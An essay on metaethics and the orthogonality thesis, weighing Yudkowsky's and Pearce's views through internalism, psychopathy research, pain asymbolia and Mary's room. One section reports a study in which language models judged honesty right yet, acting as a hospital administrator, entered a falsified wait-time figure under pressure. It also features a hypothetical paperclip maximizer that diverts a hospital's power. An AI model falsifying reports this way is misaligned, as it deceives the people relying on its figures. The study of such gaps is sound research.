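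However, Yudkowsky disagrees with the ordinary relativist, who thinks that what people ought to do depends on their own standards or those of their society. For this relativist, pebble sorters ought to sort pebbles, and slavery was right in societies that approved of it. Yudkowsky rejects both claims. If a pebble sorter let a child drown to finish a heap, he would say that it acted wrongly and p-rightly, and that we should care about the wrongness.

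Another commenter objected that morality is supposed to arbitrate between groups that want different things. If humans and pebble sorters wanted the same planet, and there was no standard above both of theirs, the planet would go to whoever had more guns or built AI first. Yudkowsky's theory can't arbitrate in this sense. It can still guide our side of the conflict, since human morality presumably forbids us to wipe out the pebble sorters or rewrite their minds, but it gives us no reason to expect that they would spare us.

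In a comment, Yudkowsky described his metaethics as "real and objective, just not universal". He denies that the same act can be right for one person and wrong for another, which is one meaning of relativism. But he is a relativist in the sense that he thinks no neutral standard favours our values over everyone else's. Many people who want morality to be objective want such a standard.

### "Right" and "here"

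Philosophers call words such as "here" and "I" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them and where. If Amina says in Paris "it's raining here" and Tomás says in Lima "it isn't raining here", their statements don't contradict each other and can both be true. If "right" refers to the standard in the speaker's mind, it seems to work in much the same way.

Richard Chappell, who raised the puzzle about green emeralds, gave a careful version of this objection. As he interprets Yudkowsky, "right" means roughly "promotes happiness, survival and other such goods", and it has this meaning because those are the goods we would want after suitable reflection. Our wants determine the word's meaning without being part of it. So a serial killer with thoroughly murderous values would speak a slightly different language, in which he could truthfully say "murder is right".

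Yudkowsky's example of the pill doesn't answer this objection, because "here" passes the same test. Amina, who is in Paris, can truthfully say, "Even if I had gone to Lima, it would still be raining here", since "here" still refers to Paris. A word can keep the same reference when a speaker imagines being different and still refer to something else when another person uses it.

Chappell also objected that the theory makes us infallible about the most basic questions. If my fundamental values determine what "right" means when I say it, I can know without investigation that those values are right. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that people don't know what their fundamental values are. This allows for a lot of moral error, just as Biko shared the standard of primes but was wrong about 91. But Biko could not have discovered that the correct heaps were the composite ones, and on Yudkowsky's theory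 we can't discover that our whole standard is mistaken either. Yudkowsky doesn't regard this as a defect, because anyone who asks whether the whole standard is wrong must use some standard to answer.

### Two communities that use the same word

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its people use the word "right" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another. But suppose that our use of the word follows what does the most good overall, and theirs follows certain strict rules. An Earthling says that it is right to tell a lie that will save five lives, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says that it isn't. They seem to disagree. But if each word refers to whatever its own speakers' usage follows, they are only talking past each other, like Amina and Tomás. Horgan and Timmons concluded that moral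 words don't get their meaning this way. They were arguing against certain naturalist realists, but the objection applies to Yudkowsky as well.

Chappell raised a similar objection using an example of two people. Bob opposes abortion, Jane supports it, and no further information would change either one's mind. Yudkowsky's theory seems to imply that they don't really disagree. Chappell thinks this is wrong, because in his view people can share the concept of morality and still disagree about it forever.

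Yudkowsky thinks humans can have real moral disagreements because our brains are very alike. When Bob and Jane argue, they are comparing guesses about what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He hopes these considered beliefs would be much closer than their present ones, but he admits they might not be. If they would be close, Bob and Jane are disagreeing about the same question, just as two pebble sorters can disagree about a heap of 1,957 pebbles. Nobody can test whether the beliefs would be close, so this remains a guess about human psychology.

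Yudkowsky accepts that we have no disagreement with a paperclip maximizer. We and the machine could agree about what is right and about what leads to the most paperclips, and still fight, as two drivers can fight over a parking space without disagreeing about any fact. It seems odder to say that we have no disagreement with the people of Moral Twin Earth, because they, unlike a paperclip maximizer, reason about what they ought to do and blame one another for not doing it. So Moral Twin Earth is a problem for Yudkowsky's account of what "right" means among creatures like us, but it doesn't give a machine any reason to care about what is right.

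### Whether it is moral realism

Yudkowsky wrote in the 2013 discussion that he was not a moral realist. Another commenter replied that the term has many meanings and listed several, most of which are in the table. The last column is based on what Yudkowsky says elsewhere.

| Version of realism | What it claims | Does Yudkowsky accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Moral claims can be true or false, and some are true | Yes |
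| Factual | Their truth depends partly on facts about the world, and not only on definitions | Yes |
| Correspondence | People's opinions alone don't make them true | Yes |
| Transexperientialism | What is good can depend on things that make no difference to anyone's experience | Unclear |
| Unconditionalism | One foundation for morality is the right one, and not merely by its own lights or somebody's | Apparently not |
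| Non-naturalism | Moral facts are something separate from the world that physics describes | No |

Yudkowsky is a realist by the weaker definitions, and the commenter couldn't see how he could deny it. Yudkowsky answered that the list of definitions left out Pearce's belief that some facts move every possible mind that knows them. He wanted to call this belief "moral realism" because he thought the term described how the matter feels from inside. The commenter suggested "magical absolutism" instead, and thought Pearce might actually be an unconditionalist.

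Yudkowsky's usage in that exchange was unusual, since realists such as Brink and Railton are externalists, who don't think moral facts move everybody. The Arbital article follows the more common usage. It claims to preserve moral realism, because it holds that there is a fact about how right something is, and to give up only the idea that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade every mind. It names Railton as a forerunner. The theory seems to be the same as in the exchange, though the label has changed.

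His disagreement with Mackie, who thought that all moral claims are false, is also smaller than it looks. Both deny that anything moves everyone who perceives it. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have to share Mackie's conclusion if goodness required such a thing, but had decided it doesn't. The Arbital article compares this to how we still call soup hot after learning that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. Chappell thought that people who reject non-natural facts would do better to follow Mackie. Whether Yudkowsky or Mackie is right makes no difference to predicting what a superintelligence would do, because they agree that no fact about goodness would force it to be good.

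### What this means for Pearce

Pearce infers from the claim that agony really is bad that anyone who fully understood it would try to end it. Yudkowsky describes a consistent position on which agony really is bad but a mind can know this without being moved. The objective badness of agony is therefore not enough to establish Pearce's conclusion. Yudkowsky's position is also a third option, so Pearce can't argue that we must choose between his own view and the view that the badness of agony is only an opinion.

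One weakness of Yudkowsky's theory of "right" is that it assumes human values, fully worked out, would fit together well enough to be a standard. If they would contradict one another, "right" might not refer to anything, and Yudkowsky makes his claim only to the extent that they are coherent. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on this theory, so a critic who refuted the theory would still have to explain why a paperclip maximizer would stop making paperclips.

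The pebble story is less effective against Pearce than against the moral realists. Learning that 13 is prime involves little feeling, so it isn't surprising that the knowledge doesn't motivate us. Pearce thinks that nobody can fully understand agony without feeling it, and that it moves whoever feels it. He can agree that most minds would ignore prime numbers and still deny that they could ignore agony once they fully understood it. When Yudkowsky says that a paperclip maximizer can know how bad agony is, he assumes that it can work this out by calculation, as we work out that 15 is 3 × 5. We can't determine from a theory about the meaning of "right" whether that assumption is true.

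## Whether knowing what is right moves an agent to do it

Yudkowsky thinks a paperclip maximizer could know that causing agony is wrong and cause it anyway. Many philosophers would deny that such a machine knows this, because they think being reluctant to do something is part of judging it wrong. If they are right, a machine that came to believe the moral truth would have some motive to act on it, which is the third premise of the realists' four-premise argument.

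### Two claims of Hume's

Hume's is–ought gap is an obvious objection to the critics, but it doesn't settle whether moral knowledge motivates, as the case of Ruth the thief showed. A paperclip maximizer can't infer from the pain its plan will cause that it ought to drop the plan, unless it also accepts that nobody ought to cause severe pain for the sake of paperclips. A moral realist expects a superintelligence to accept that premise because it is true, and Hume's point doesn't rule this out.

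Closing the gap wouldn't help the critics much either. Even if someone proved from physics alone that causing pain is wrong, the machine might accept the proof and keep causing pain, as Ruth accepts that theft is wrong and takes the wallet anyway.

Facts can also motivate people without any inference. The smell of bread makes people hungry, though "I ought to eat" doesn't follow from "there is bread nearby". Pearce's example of the hand in the fire relies on this, and he is right that people can be motivated to act without first proving that they ought to.

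Hume also thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone who lacks a relevant desire. Someone who believes that a bus leaves at nine won't get up to catch it unless they want to go somewhere. Bostrom notes that this view, the Humean theory of motivation, would support the orthogonality thesis, because a superintelligence could acquire any belief about right and wrong and still lack the desire it needed to act on it.

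According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most sophisticated argument for the Humean theory is that beliefs and desires have different functions. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, my belief is mistaken and I should drop it. If I want there to be milk in the fridge and there isn't, I have made no mistake, and I go to the shop. A belief that motivated by itself would apparently need to have both functions. Opponents answer that one state of mind could have both if the functions concerned different things. A kind person's state of mind might be both a belief that somebody's pain ought to stop and a desire that it stop.

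The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau adds a case in which a belief seems to motivate action. A woman convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer and enrols in law school, but the coursework bores her, and after a summer of carpentry she realizes that carpentry is what she loves. He thinks a false belief about her desires led her to law school. A Humean can reply that she wanted to please her parents or earn a lawyer's income. Neither side has found a decisive argument, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on the Humean theory.

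### Smith's rational agent

Michael Smith offers one of the best arguments for internalism, the view that the motive to act comes with the moral judgement. Suppose Kofi argues with a friend about eating meat and becomes convinced that it is wrong. If he is good and strong-willed, we expect him to start wanting to give it up. An internalist can easily explain why his motives change when his judgement does.

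Smith thinks an externalist can explain it only by supposing that Kofi has a general desire to do whatever is right. Kofi would then care about pigs only because caring about them turned out to be right, and Smith calls this kind of motive "a fetish". Externalists reply that Kofi can want to do right and also care about pigs directly. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir suggests that the desire to be moral may start this direct concern, which then continues on its own.

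This argument concerns good people. Even if Smith is right about Kofi, we can't infer that a paperclip maximizer's motives would follow its moral judgements, because it may not resemble a good person in the relevant way.

In Smith's own version of internalism, anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. He holds that believing an act is right means believing that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. A gambler who is convinced that she would want herself to stop if she were thinking clearly, but who has no wish at all to stop, seems to be at odds with herself. Smith thinks the same is true of a person who makes a moral judgement without any motive to act on it.

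This version is the most useful to critics of the orthogonality thesis. They can accept that people like Ruth exist, but say that she is irrational and that a superintelligence wouldn't be.

The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that Smith's condition makes his claim trivial. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what you judge best, then it is true by definition that practically rational people want to do what they judge best. We would learn nothing from this about Ruth or a machine.

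More importantly for this debate, Smith's account leaves open whether every fully rational agent would end up wanting the same things, whatever it wanted at first. As far as anyone has shown, a paperclip maximizer that knew every fact and had no inconsistent desires would still want itself to want paperclips. Convergence among rational agents would give the critics what they need, but it is a stronger relative of Armstrong's convergence thesis, and internalism doesn't provide an argument for it.

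### Realists who think knowledge isn't enough

David Brink objects that internalism makes amoralists like Ruth inconceivable, when we seem to have no trouble conceiving of her. Internalists can answer that we only think we are conceiving of her, just as someone who hasn't seen the proof that there is no largest prime number might think they were conceiving of one.

They have a harder time explaining away the case of a woman who has worked for 20 years to help the sick and poor. She decides she has done enough and no longer wants to continue, but she still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, she means what she says, and after 20 years of doing what she thought she ought to do, she presumably understands the word "ought".

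Some internalists have loosened their view to allow for her, saying that a moral judgement needn't motivate every time, as long as it has the right connection to judgements that do, such as the woman's own earlier ones. Jon Tresan considers a version in which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with the same content motivate people in the believer's community. On this version, if we counted as a machine's community, the machine could have moral beliefs that didn't motivate it at all, because beliefs with the same content motivate us.

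Externalists have to explain why most people care about doing right. Brink answers that moral motivation may rest on something deep in human nature, such as sympathy, and so could be "widespread and predictable, even if it is neither necessary, nor universal, nor overriding". Peter Railton appeals to people's wish to be able to justify their conduct from a more impartial standpoint. He adds that if we want people to take morality seriously, we should ask how to change the way we live so that moral conduct serves the ends they already have. A paperclip maximizer has no sympathy and doesn't care whether it can justify itself, so on either account it could know what is right and have no reason to do it.

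Brink and Railton are externalists as well as moral realists, so moral realism alone doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. Realists have a motive to be externalists, because internalism and the Humean theory together threaten their view. If moral judgements always motivate, and beliefs by themselves never do, then moral judgements aren't beliefs and can't be true. Philosophers who want to keep moral truth have avoided this conclusion in different ways, which have different implications for whether a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would act on it.

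| Philosopher | Do moral judgements always motivate? | Can a belief motivate without a desire? | What a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railton | No | No | Act on it only if it had a suitable desire |
| Shafer-Landau | No | Yes | Perhaps act on it, but not necessarily |
| Smith | Yes, in practically rational agents | No | Have some motive to act on it, if it were rational in his sense |
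| John McDowell | Yes, when the judgement comes with a full moral understanding | Yes | Have some motive to act on it, if it had that understanding |

McDowell's view is the closest to Pearce's, because both trace a lack of concern to a lack of understanding.

### Facts with a built-in motive

As Mackie interprets him, Plato thought it safe to give philosopher-kings unlimited power because their education would show them what goodness is, and this knowledge would make them pursue it whatever else they wanted. People who expect a superintelligence to be good because it would know what is good make nearly the same argument.

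Mackie agreed with Plato about what objective values would have to be like. He wrote that anyone who knew of an objective good would pursue it because it would have "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it". Nothing else we know about has this property. A patient who learns that an antibiotic will cure her infection takes it because she wants to get better. If she didn't want to get better, she could learn the same fact and not take it. Mackie concluded that there are no objective values.

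Mackie concludes too quickly that there are no objective moral facts, since many real things seemed unlike anything else when people first came across them. Realists also needn't believe that moral facts motivate everyone who knows them, and Brink's realism doesn't depend on this. Mackie's argument does more damage to the belief that a superintelligence would be good because it knew the moral truth. Someone who thinks moral knowledge would reform any paperclip maximizer does need facts that motivate every mind that knows them.

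Christine Korsgaard replies that the world does contain things that can "tell us what to do and make us do it", namely people and other animals. She has a point, since most adults will stop for a child crying in the street. But some walk past, and Mackie was asking about things that would move anyone who knew of them.

Chappell uses his puzzle about the emeralds to show that there may be odd facts about what we ought to believe, but the puzzle also doesn't explain why knowing such facts would motivate an agent. A man can agree that his fear of flying is unreasonable and still refuse to board the plane. If knowing what he ought to feel doesn't change what he feels, it is hard to see why a machine that knows what it ought to want would have to want it.

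### A motive that loses

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis can hold even if the Humean theory is false and some beliefs motivate by themselves. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive its moral beliefs produce. The factory machine illustrates how little internalism requires. Suppose that when it learns that pain is bad, it acquires some motive to prevent pain and starts to count each expected day of severe pain as a loss of one paperclip.

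Suppose the machine's score is the number of paperclips minus a penalty of one paperclip per day of pain. Diverting the hospital's electricity would produce 40 million paperclips and cause 82,000 days of pain, so it scores 39,918,000. Carrying on as usual would produce 10 million paperclips and cause 2,000 days of pain, so it scores 9,998,000. The machine therefore diverts the electricity. It would carry on as usual only if the penalty were more than 375 paperclips per day of pain, and it would close the factory only if the penalty were above about 6,667. Internalism requires only that the penalty be greater than zero, and internalists generally take no position on its size.

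We also can't assume that a small motive to reduce pain would grow, because the machine would reject a rule that gave pain more weight, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

In Bostrom's other possibilities, the agent never acquires the motive to do what is right. It might be highly intelligent without having the beliefs that would motivate it. It might be so unlike us that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires, and only searches for plans that lead to its goal. Or it might lack the faculty needed to comprehend moral facts.

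Internalism makes this last suggestion less contrived than it may seem to a realist, who expects a superintelligence to master ethics along with everything else. Internalists hold that having a moral belief takes more than having the right information. If a machine could predict exactly which acts people would call wrong, but used those predictions only to make more paperclips, it would have the information without yet having moral beliefs by an internalist's own standard.

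Internalism puts the realists' second and third premises in tension. It supports the third, that moral beliefs motivate, but makes it harder to establish the second, that intelligence alone would produce moral beliefs. Nadia, the reader who put invented probabilities on the four premises, arrived at 24 per cent. If a book on internalism persuades her that moral beliefs always motivate, she can raise the third premise from 70 to 100 per cent, and the total rises to 34 per cent. But she should then wonder whether an intelligent machine would have moral beliefs. If she lowers the second premise from 70 to 50 per cent, the total falls back to about 24 per cent.

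### The realists' rejoinder

In a footnote, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* admits that a strong enough externalism would block its argument, but gives two reasons for thinking that moral beliefs constrain what an agent wants.

The bolder claim is that when an ideally rational agent judges something wrong, it has a decisive reason not to make that thing its final goal. But an agent can have a decisive reason without acting on it, unless "ideally rational" implies that the agent does what it has most reason to do. Like Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays, a paperclip maximizer that ignored a decisive moral reason might deserve to be called irrational but could still be superb at planning.

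The more modest reason is that believing that an act is wrong gives a sufficiently rational agent some motive not to do it. The post grants that other motives could outweigh this one, so it needs some reason to think that the moral motive would usually be strong. Human behaviour may not provide one, because our moral motives come with sympathy, shame and fear of other people's disapproval, and a machine might have none of these.

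The post also concedes that its argument doesn't work against Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis, the claim that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. So the argument can at most support a claim about what superintelligences tend to be like.

### Psychopaths

Philosophers usually argue about invented amoralists, such as Ruth. Psychopaths, who lack empathy and guilt and often behave very badly, seem to be real ones, but we first need to find out whether they make moral judgments as other people do.

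*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. Each man answered 21 dilemmas about whether to harm someone, usually to prevent a greater harm. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody flips a switch that sends it towards one person. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

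All three groups said yes more often to harm at a distance, such as flipping the switch, than to harm with their own hands, and overall answers did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .81). Their emotional reactions apparently did differ, because in a separate stress test the stress hormone cortisol rose clearly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders.

The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It included only 14 psychopathic offenders, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. On four dilemmas about harming one person to help others, they approved of the harm 20 to 40 per cent more often than the other men. Participants were also asked "Would you do it?", which measures what they would choose and only indirectly what they think is right. Decent people disagree about the study's dilemmas, so giving the usual answers doesn't show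 that someone understands why theft or assault is wrong. Cima and colleagues describe earlier studies in which psychopaths typically judged hitting a waiter and wearing pyjamas to a restaurant to be equally forbidden, though other researchers dispute that result.

A larger body of evidence points in roughly the same direction. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at .16 with unusual answers to dilemmas and at .10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that psychopathy accounts for, which is about 2.6 per cent for answers and 1 per cent for reasoning. An unusual answer meant being more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, which a utilitarian would often call the right answer.

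Other researchers have found gaps in psychopathic people's moral knowledge. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy made little difference to judgements about hurting people physically but impaired judgements about frightening them. Judgements about causing fear also predicted how much people with psychopathic traits used aggression to get what they wanted. If this is right, some people who seem to know that an act is wrong and not care actually fail to know it, as an internalist would expect.

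Internalists can also say that a psychopath who calls theft wrong only means that other people call it wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's standards, so neither difference alone explains their moral judgments.

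The closest evidence for amoralists comes from studies that ask people separately what is right and what they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues report that people with strong psychopathic traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged to be right. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites this and another study for the same pattern, and adds that psychopathic people seem to find moral conflicts less unpleasant than others. The choices were imaginary, but this is what we would expect of people who know what is right and care less about it.

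None of this refutes internalism. One person who sincerely judged an act wrong and had no motive to avoid it would disprove the view that moral judgements always bring some motivation, but these studies didn't try to measure faint motives. A thief may be slightly reluctant and steal anyway. Smith's version is even harder to refute, since he can call an unmoved psychopath practically irrational. The evidence does count against expecting good conduct wherever we find correct moral judgements. It is a weaker guide to very intelligent minds, because the average IQ was about 82 among the seven psychopathic offenders in the Dutch study whose scores were available.

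### Patients who lost the motive

Roskies thinks some patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, are a better counterexample. They score normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning and give normal answers about what people ought to do, yet they have trouble following social rules in their own lives. Doctors call the condition "acquired sociopathy". When most people see something upsetting, their skin conducts electricity slightly better. These patients lack this response, which Roskies takes as a sign that their moral judgements no longer motivate them.

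Her critics say that the patients may have lost some grasp of moral concepts, may be repeating judgements they made before the injury, or may still have motives that skin conductance doesn't reveal. The patients' judgements also aren't entirely normal. Cima and colleagues mention earlier research in which patients with this damage were more willing than other people to approve of harming someone directly when this would benefit others.

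People who suffer the injury early in life may become violent, but those who suffer it later don't. The later group may still have some moral motivation, or may only have kept their law-abiding habits. Roskies herself wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet done the best-designed tests. Her patients are a problem mainly for the view that every moral judgement motivates. Smith can again reply that the injury made them irrational, a reply Roskies considers trivial.

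### Language models that act against their own judgement

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether five small, openly available language models do what they judge to be right. It used 248 scenarios, most of which offered a reward for breaking a moral norm. In one, a hospital administrator called Dana can help to save three jobs, including her own, by reporting an average emergency-room wait of 29 minutes when the true figure is 38. The model judged in one session which option Dana should choose, and acted as Dana in another. OLMo-3 consistently judged the honest figure right, but entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. In 19 per cent of the scenarios chosen because its conduct showed signs of giving way, it acted against its judgement in most attempts, compared with 10 per cent when the scenario contained no pressure. That difference was on the edge of statistical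 significance. Only two of the five models, one of them Meta's Llama 3.1, showed a gap between judgement and action across the whole set. Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same starting point as Llama 3.1, showed none, so the difference came from the later training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents.

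An internalist can say that these models don't sincerely judge anything and only predict what people would call wrong. If so, their conduct isn't evidence against either version of internalism, but their good moral answers also aren't evidence that they will behave well.

The models reasoned before they judged but had to act at once, which also makes the gap between judgement and action look larger. OLMo-3 leaned towards the wrong option when acting even with nothing at stake. When Reblitz-Richardson let the two models with a gap reason about the stakes before acting, they moved back towards their own judgements. A moral realist might find this encouraging, since it looks like intelligence improving conduct. But in scenarios where following a written rule would harm somebody who wasn't present, the extra reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule.

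## Whether suffering can be understood without being felt

Pearce can accept that people often know an act is wrong and do it anyway. He would say that they know this without fully understanding the victim's agony, and that anyone who did fully understand it could not go on causing it. In the 2013 LessWrong thread, a commenter, apparently Rob Bensinger, pointed out that this claim depends on two assumptions that are not about ethics. The first is that the feel of an experience is inseparable from its power to motivate, so that no one could be in anguish without wanting it to stop. The second is that a mind has to have an experience in order to know everything about it.

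### Why happiness seems compelling

Yudkowsky thinks Pearce has mistaken a fact about his own brain for a fact about happiness. On his account, a brain keeps an internal record of what it is motivated to pursue. When we look inward, we can't see that this is a record or how it works. We notice only a quality of desirableness that seems to belong to happiness itself. So when we imagine another mind that fully understands happiness, we assume it would recognize this quality and want happiness too. Rotten meat likewise seems disgusting in itself, but a vulture that knew everything about rotten meat would still eat it.

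Nobody has found this record in a brain, so the diagnosis is a conjecture. Yudkowsky told Pearce that even someone who doubted the details shouldn't be confident that happiness motivates every mind as long as nobody knows why it feels so compelling.

Pearce's counterexample was the bliss without desire that opioid drugs can bring. He argued that the goodness of this bliss can't simply reflect motivation, because the user has none. Yudkowsky said he was near the limit of what he could answer confidently. He suggested that the bliss does motivate, because remembering it makes the user want the drug again. He also imagined a "superBuddhist" who has lost all capacity for desire, and thought this person would have lost the capacity for happiness too. He thought we might still envy the superBuddhist, but only because we imagine his state with our own desires attached.

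The counterexample is also a problem for Pearce, whose argument requires that anyone who fully grasps a feeling be moved by it. If a person can be in perfect bliss and want nothing, even having a feeling doesn't guarantee being moved by it. He could instead claim that only suffering is inseparable from motivation. That would be enough for his prediction that a superintelligence would end suffering, but not for his hope that it would spread bliss.

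### Pain that people don't mind

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition, caused by brain damage, in which people say they feel pain but don't mind it. In 1988 the neurologists Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda described six such patients. Their basic sensation was intact, but they didn't pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on their bodies and showed little or no distress. The damage varied but always included the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex.

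Pearce can say that these patients, who seem to have pain without the motive to avoid it, don't have agony. They still have the sensation of pain but have lost its awfulness, and his claim is about the awfulness. To refute him, we would need someone who finds a pain dreadful but has no wish for it to stop, and people with asymbolia don't describe their pain as dreadful.

The philosopher Colin Klein interprets the condition differently. Berthier's patients also failed to react when the doctors made threatening gestures, and most ignored spoken threats. Klein thinks they have lost a general concern for their own bodies, so pain no longer moves them. If he is right, pain moves us only because we already care about the body that hurts. A mind that cared about its body only as a tool for making paperclips might then feel pain but be moved by it only when the damage threatened production.

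Patients on morphine often report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Experiments with opioids don't always bear this out. In 1979 Richard Gracely and colleagues gave volunteers fentanyl, another opioid, and stimulated the nerves in their teeth. They asked the volunteers to choose words describing how strong the pain was and, separately, how unpleasant it was. The drug lowered their ratings of the pain's strength but not of its unpleasantness.

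In a 1997 study by Pierre Rainville and colleagues, hypnotized volunteers held a hand in painfully hot water while the experimenters suggested that it was becoming more or less unpleasant. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness changed, but their ratings of intensity hardly did. Brain scans showed matching changes in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the brain, but not in the main area that registers touch. So the intensity of a pain and its unpleasantness can vary separately. The volunteers presumably still wanted to take their hands out of the water whenever it felt unpleasant.

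In the 2013 thread, a blood donor said that the needle prick hurts but doesn't disturb him. Pearce replies in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), HedWeb's archive of his LessWrong comments, that nobody relishes being waterboarded or enjoys uncontrollable panic. He thinks masochists enjoy pain only because it releases the body's own opioids in certain settings, and that a drug that blocked these would remove the enjoyment. He concludes that with extreme distress, "being disturbing is intrinsic to the experience itself".

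Pearce is probably right that extreme distress disturbs every human being and every cow. The blood donor replied that this shows only that everyone finds their own panic unwelcome, not that panic feels the same to everyone. Pearce's examples also all come from animals whose nervous systems evolved to keep them alive, so they don't show whether a mind with a different history could feel the same distress without being disturbed.

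### Liking and wanting

The best evidence that feelings and motives can occur separately comes from research on pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge judges how much rats like a taste by watching their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter things. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward systems of some rats. These rats stopped eating and had to be fed by tube to survive. But when sugar water ran into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as other rats did. In other experiments, electrical stimulation of the brain made rats eat much more without any sign that they enjoyed the food more.

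Berridge calls these two processes "liking" and "wanting", in quotation marks because he measures reactions, and a rat that licks its lips may or may not feel pleasure. With that caution, his results suggest that the brain needs an extra mechanism to get from enjoying something to pursuing it, and an engineer could leave such a mechanism out. It is less clear whether the same is true of suffering.

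Some philosophers define a pleasant sensation as one that the person having it wants to be having, so no one can feel pleasure without wanting it. But this definition doesn't determine which sensations a particular mind will want. If a machine had the sensation we get from a burn and didn't mind it, then on this view it wouldn't be suffering, and it would still have no reason to stop burning people.

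### Mad pain

The philosopher David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain has none of the usual effects. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no inclination to stop it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who behaves as we do when hurt, but whose pain consists of cavities inflating in his feet. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, explains why it is hard for one theory to allow for both. A theory that defines pain by its usual causes and effects implies that the madman isn't in pain, while one that defines it as a particular state of human nerves implies that the Martian isn't.

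Lewis's solution was that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that usually has those causes and effects in creatures of its kind. The madman is in the brain state that makes other people wince, so he is in pain, and it hurts. Lewis's *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) treats what makes a state pain and how that state feels as the same question, so he didn't think his account left out the feeling.

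Bensinger mentioned the madman because, if such a person is possible, someone can feel pain fully without being moved by it. He added that some people deny that the madman would be in pain, and that their view lends some support to Pearce.

Even if Lewis is right, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence could be like the madman, who is in pain only because other humans are normal. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says it would be right to consider a man called Karl entirely on his own only if Karl were a unique being. A superintelligence might well be unique. If it were, and nothing inside it did what pain does in us, it would apparently have no pain to be indifferent to.

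Many philosophers find it odd that one man's pain should depend on what happens in other people. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) illustrates the objection with a case in which Lewis's theory seems to allow us to stop somebody's pain by killing others of his kind, without touching him. *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?* (2012) defends the theory, which it calls "widely derided". The madman is therefore weak evidence for either side. As far as we can tell, we can describe him without contradiction, but people thought the same about Ruth the thief, and internalists deny that she could exist.

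### Mary and the tomato

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson set out the knowledge argument using the example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people who see it. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would obviously learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

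If Jackson is right, a machine could know all the physical facts about agony and still not know what agony is like. Pearce similarly thinks that understanding a bat requires experiencing echolocation, and that a perfect account of how the bat's brain echolocates is not enough.

Jackson also argued in 1982 that these extra qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. If that were true, the awfulness of agony could not cause a person to act or a superintelligence to change its plans. So Pearce can use the knowledge argument only if he rejects Jackson's claim. Jackson later abandoned the argument and came to think that Mary learns no new fact.

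Physicalists, who think that all facts are physical facts, have replied to Jackson in several ways. Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would be surprised. He said that if somebody tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice at once, because she would know exactly how blue things affect her. In his view, we expect her to be surprised only because we can't imagine knowing that much.

Others accept that Mary learns something but say that it is a fact she already knew, in a new form. Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly, and she still learns something when she finds out that Clark Kent can fly, although they are the same man. On this view, Mary similarly comes to think about a familiar brain state in a new way, by having it.

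Lewis, following Laurence Nemirow, thought that Mary gains abilities rather than information. His own example was Vegemite, the yeast spread. No lesson in chemistry or physiology will teach you what Vegemite tastes like. On his account, tasting it makes you able to recognise the taste, imagine it and predict whether you would want a second helping, but it doesn't rule out any possibility about the world that was open before. Lewis compares us to a device that can store any description of a pattern but gains the ability to recognise the pattern only after seeing it.

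Yudkowsky made a similar argument to Pearce. For Yudkowsky, knowing something means narrowing down the ways the world could be. A paperclip maximizer could predict exactly how much you would want to be happy, why you would write essays about it, and everything else you would do. If it still doesn't "know" happiness because happiness doesn't move it, Yudkowsky argued, then Pearce doesn't know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximizer, because he isn't moved to make paperclips. Pearce doubted that any such feeling about paperclips could exist without pleasure or pain behind it.

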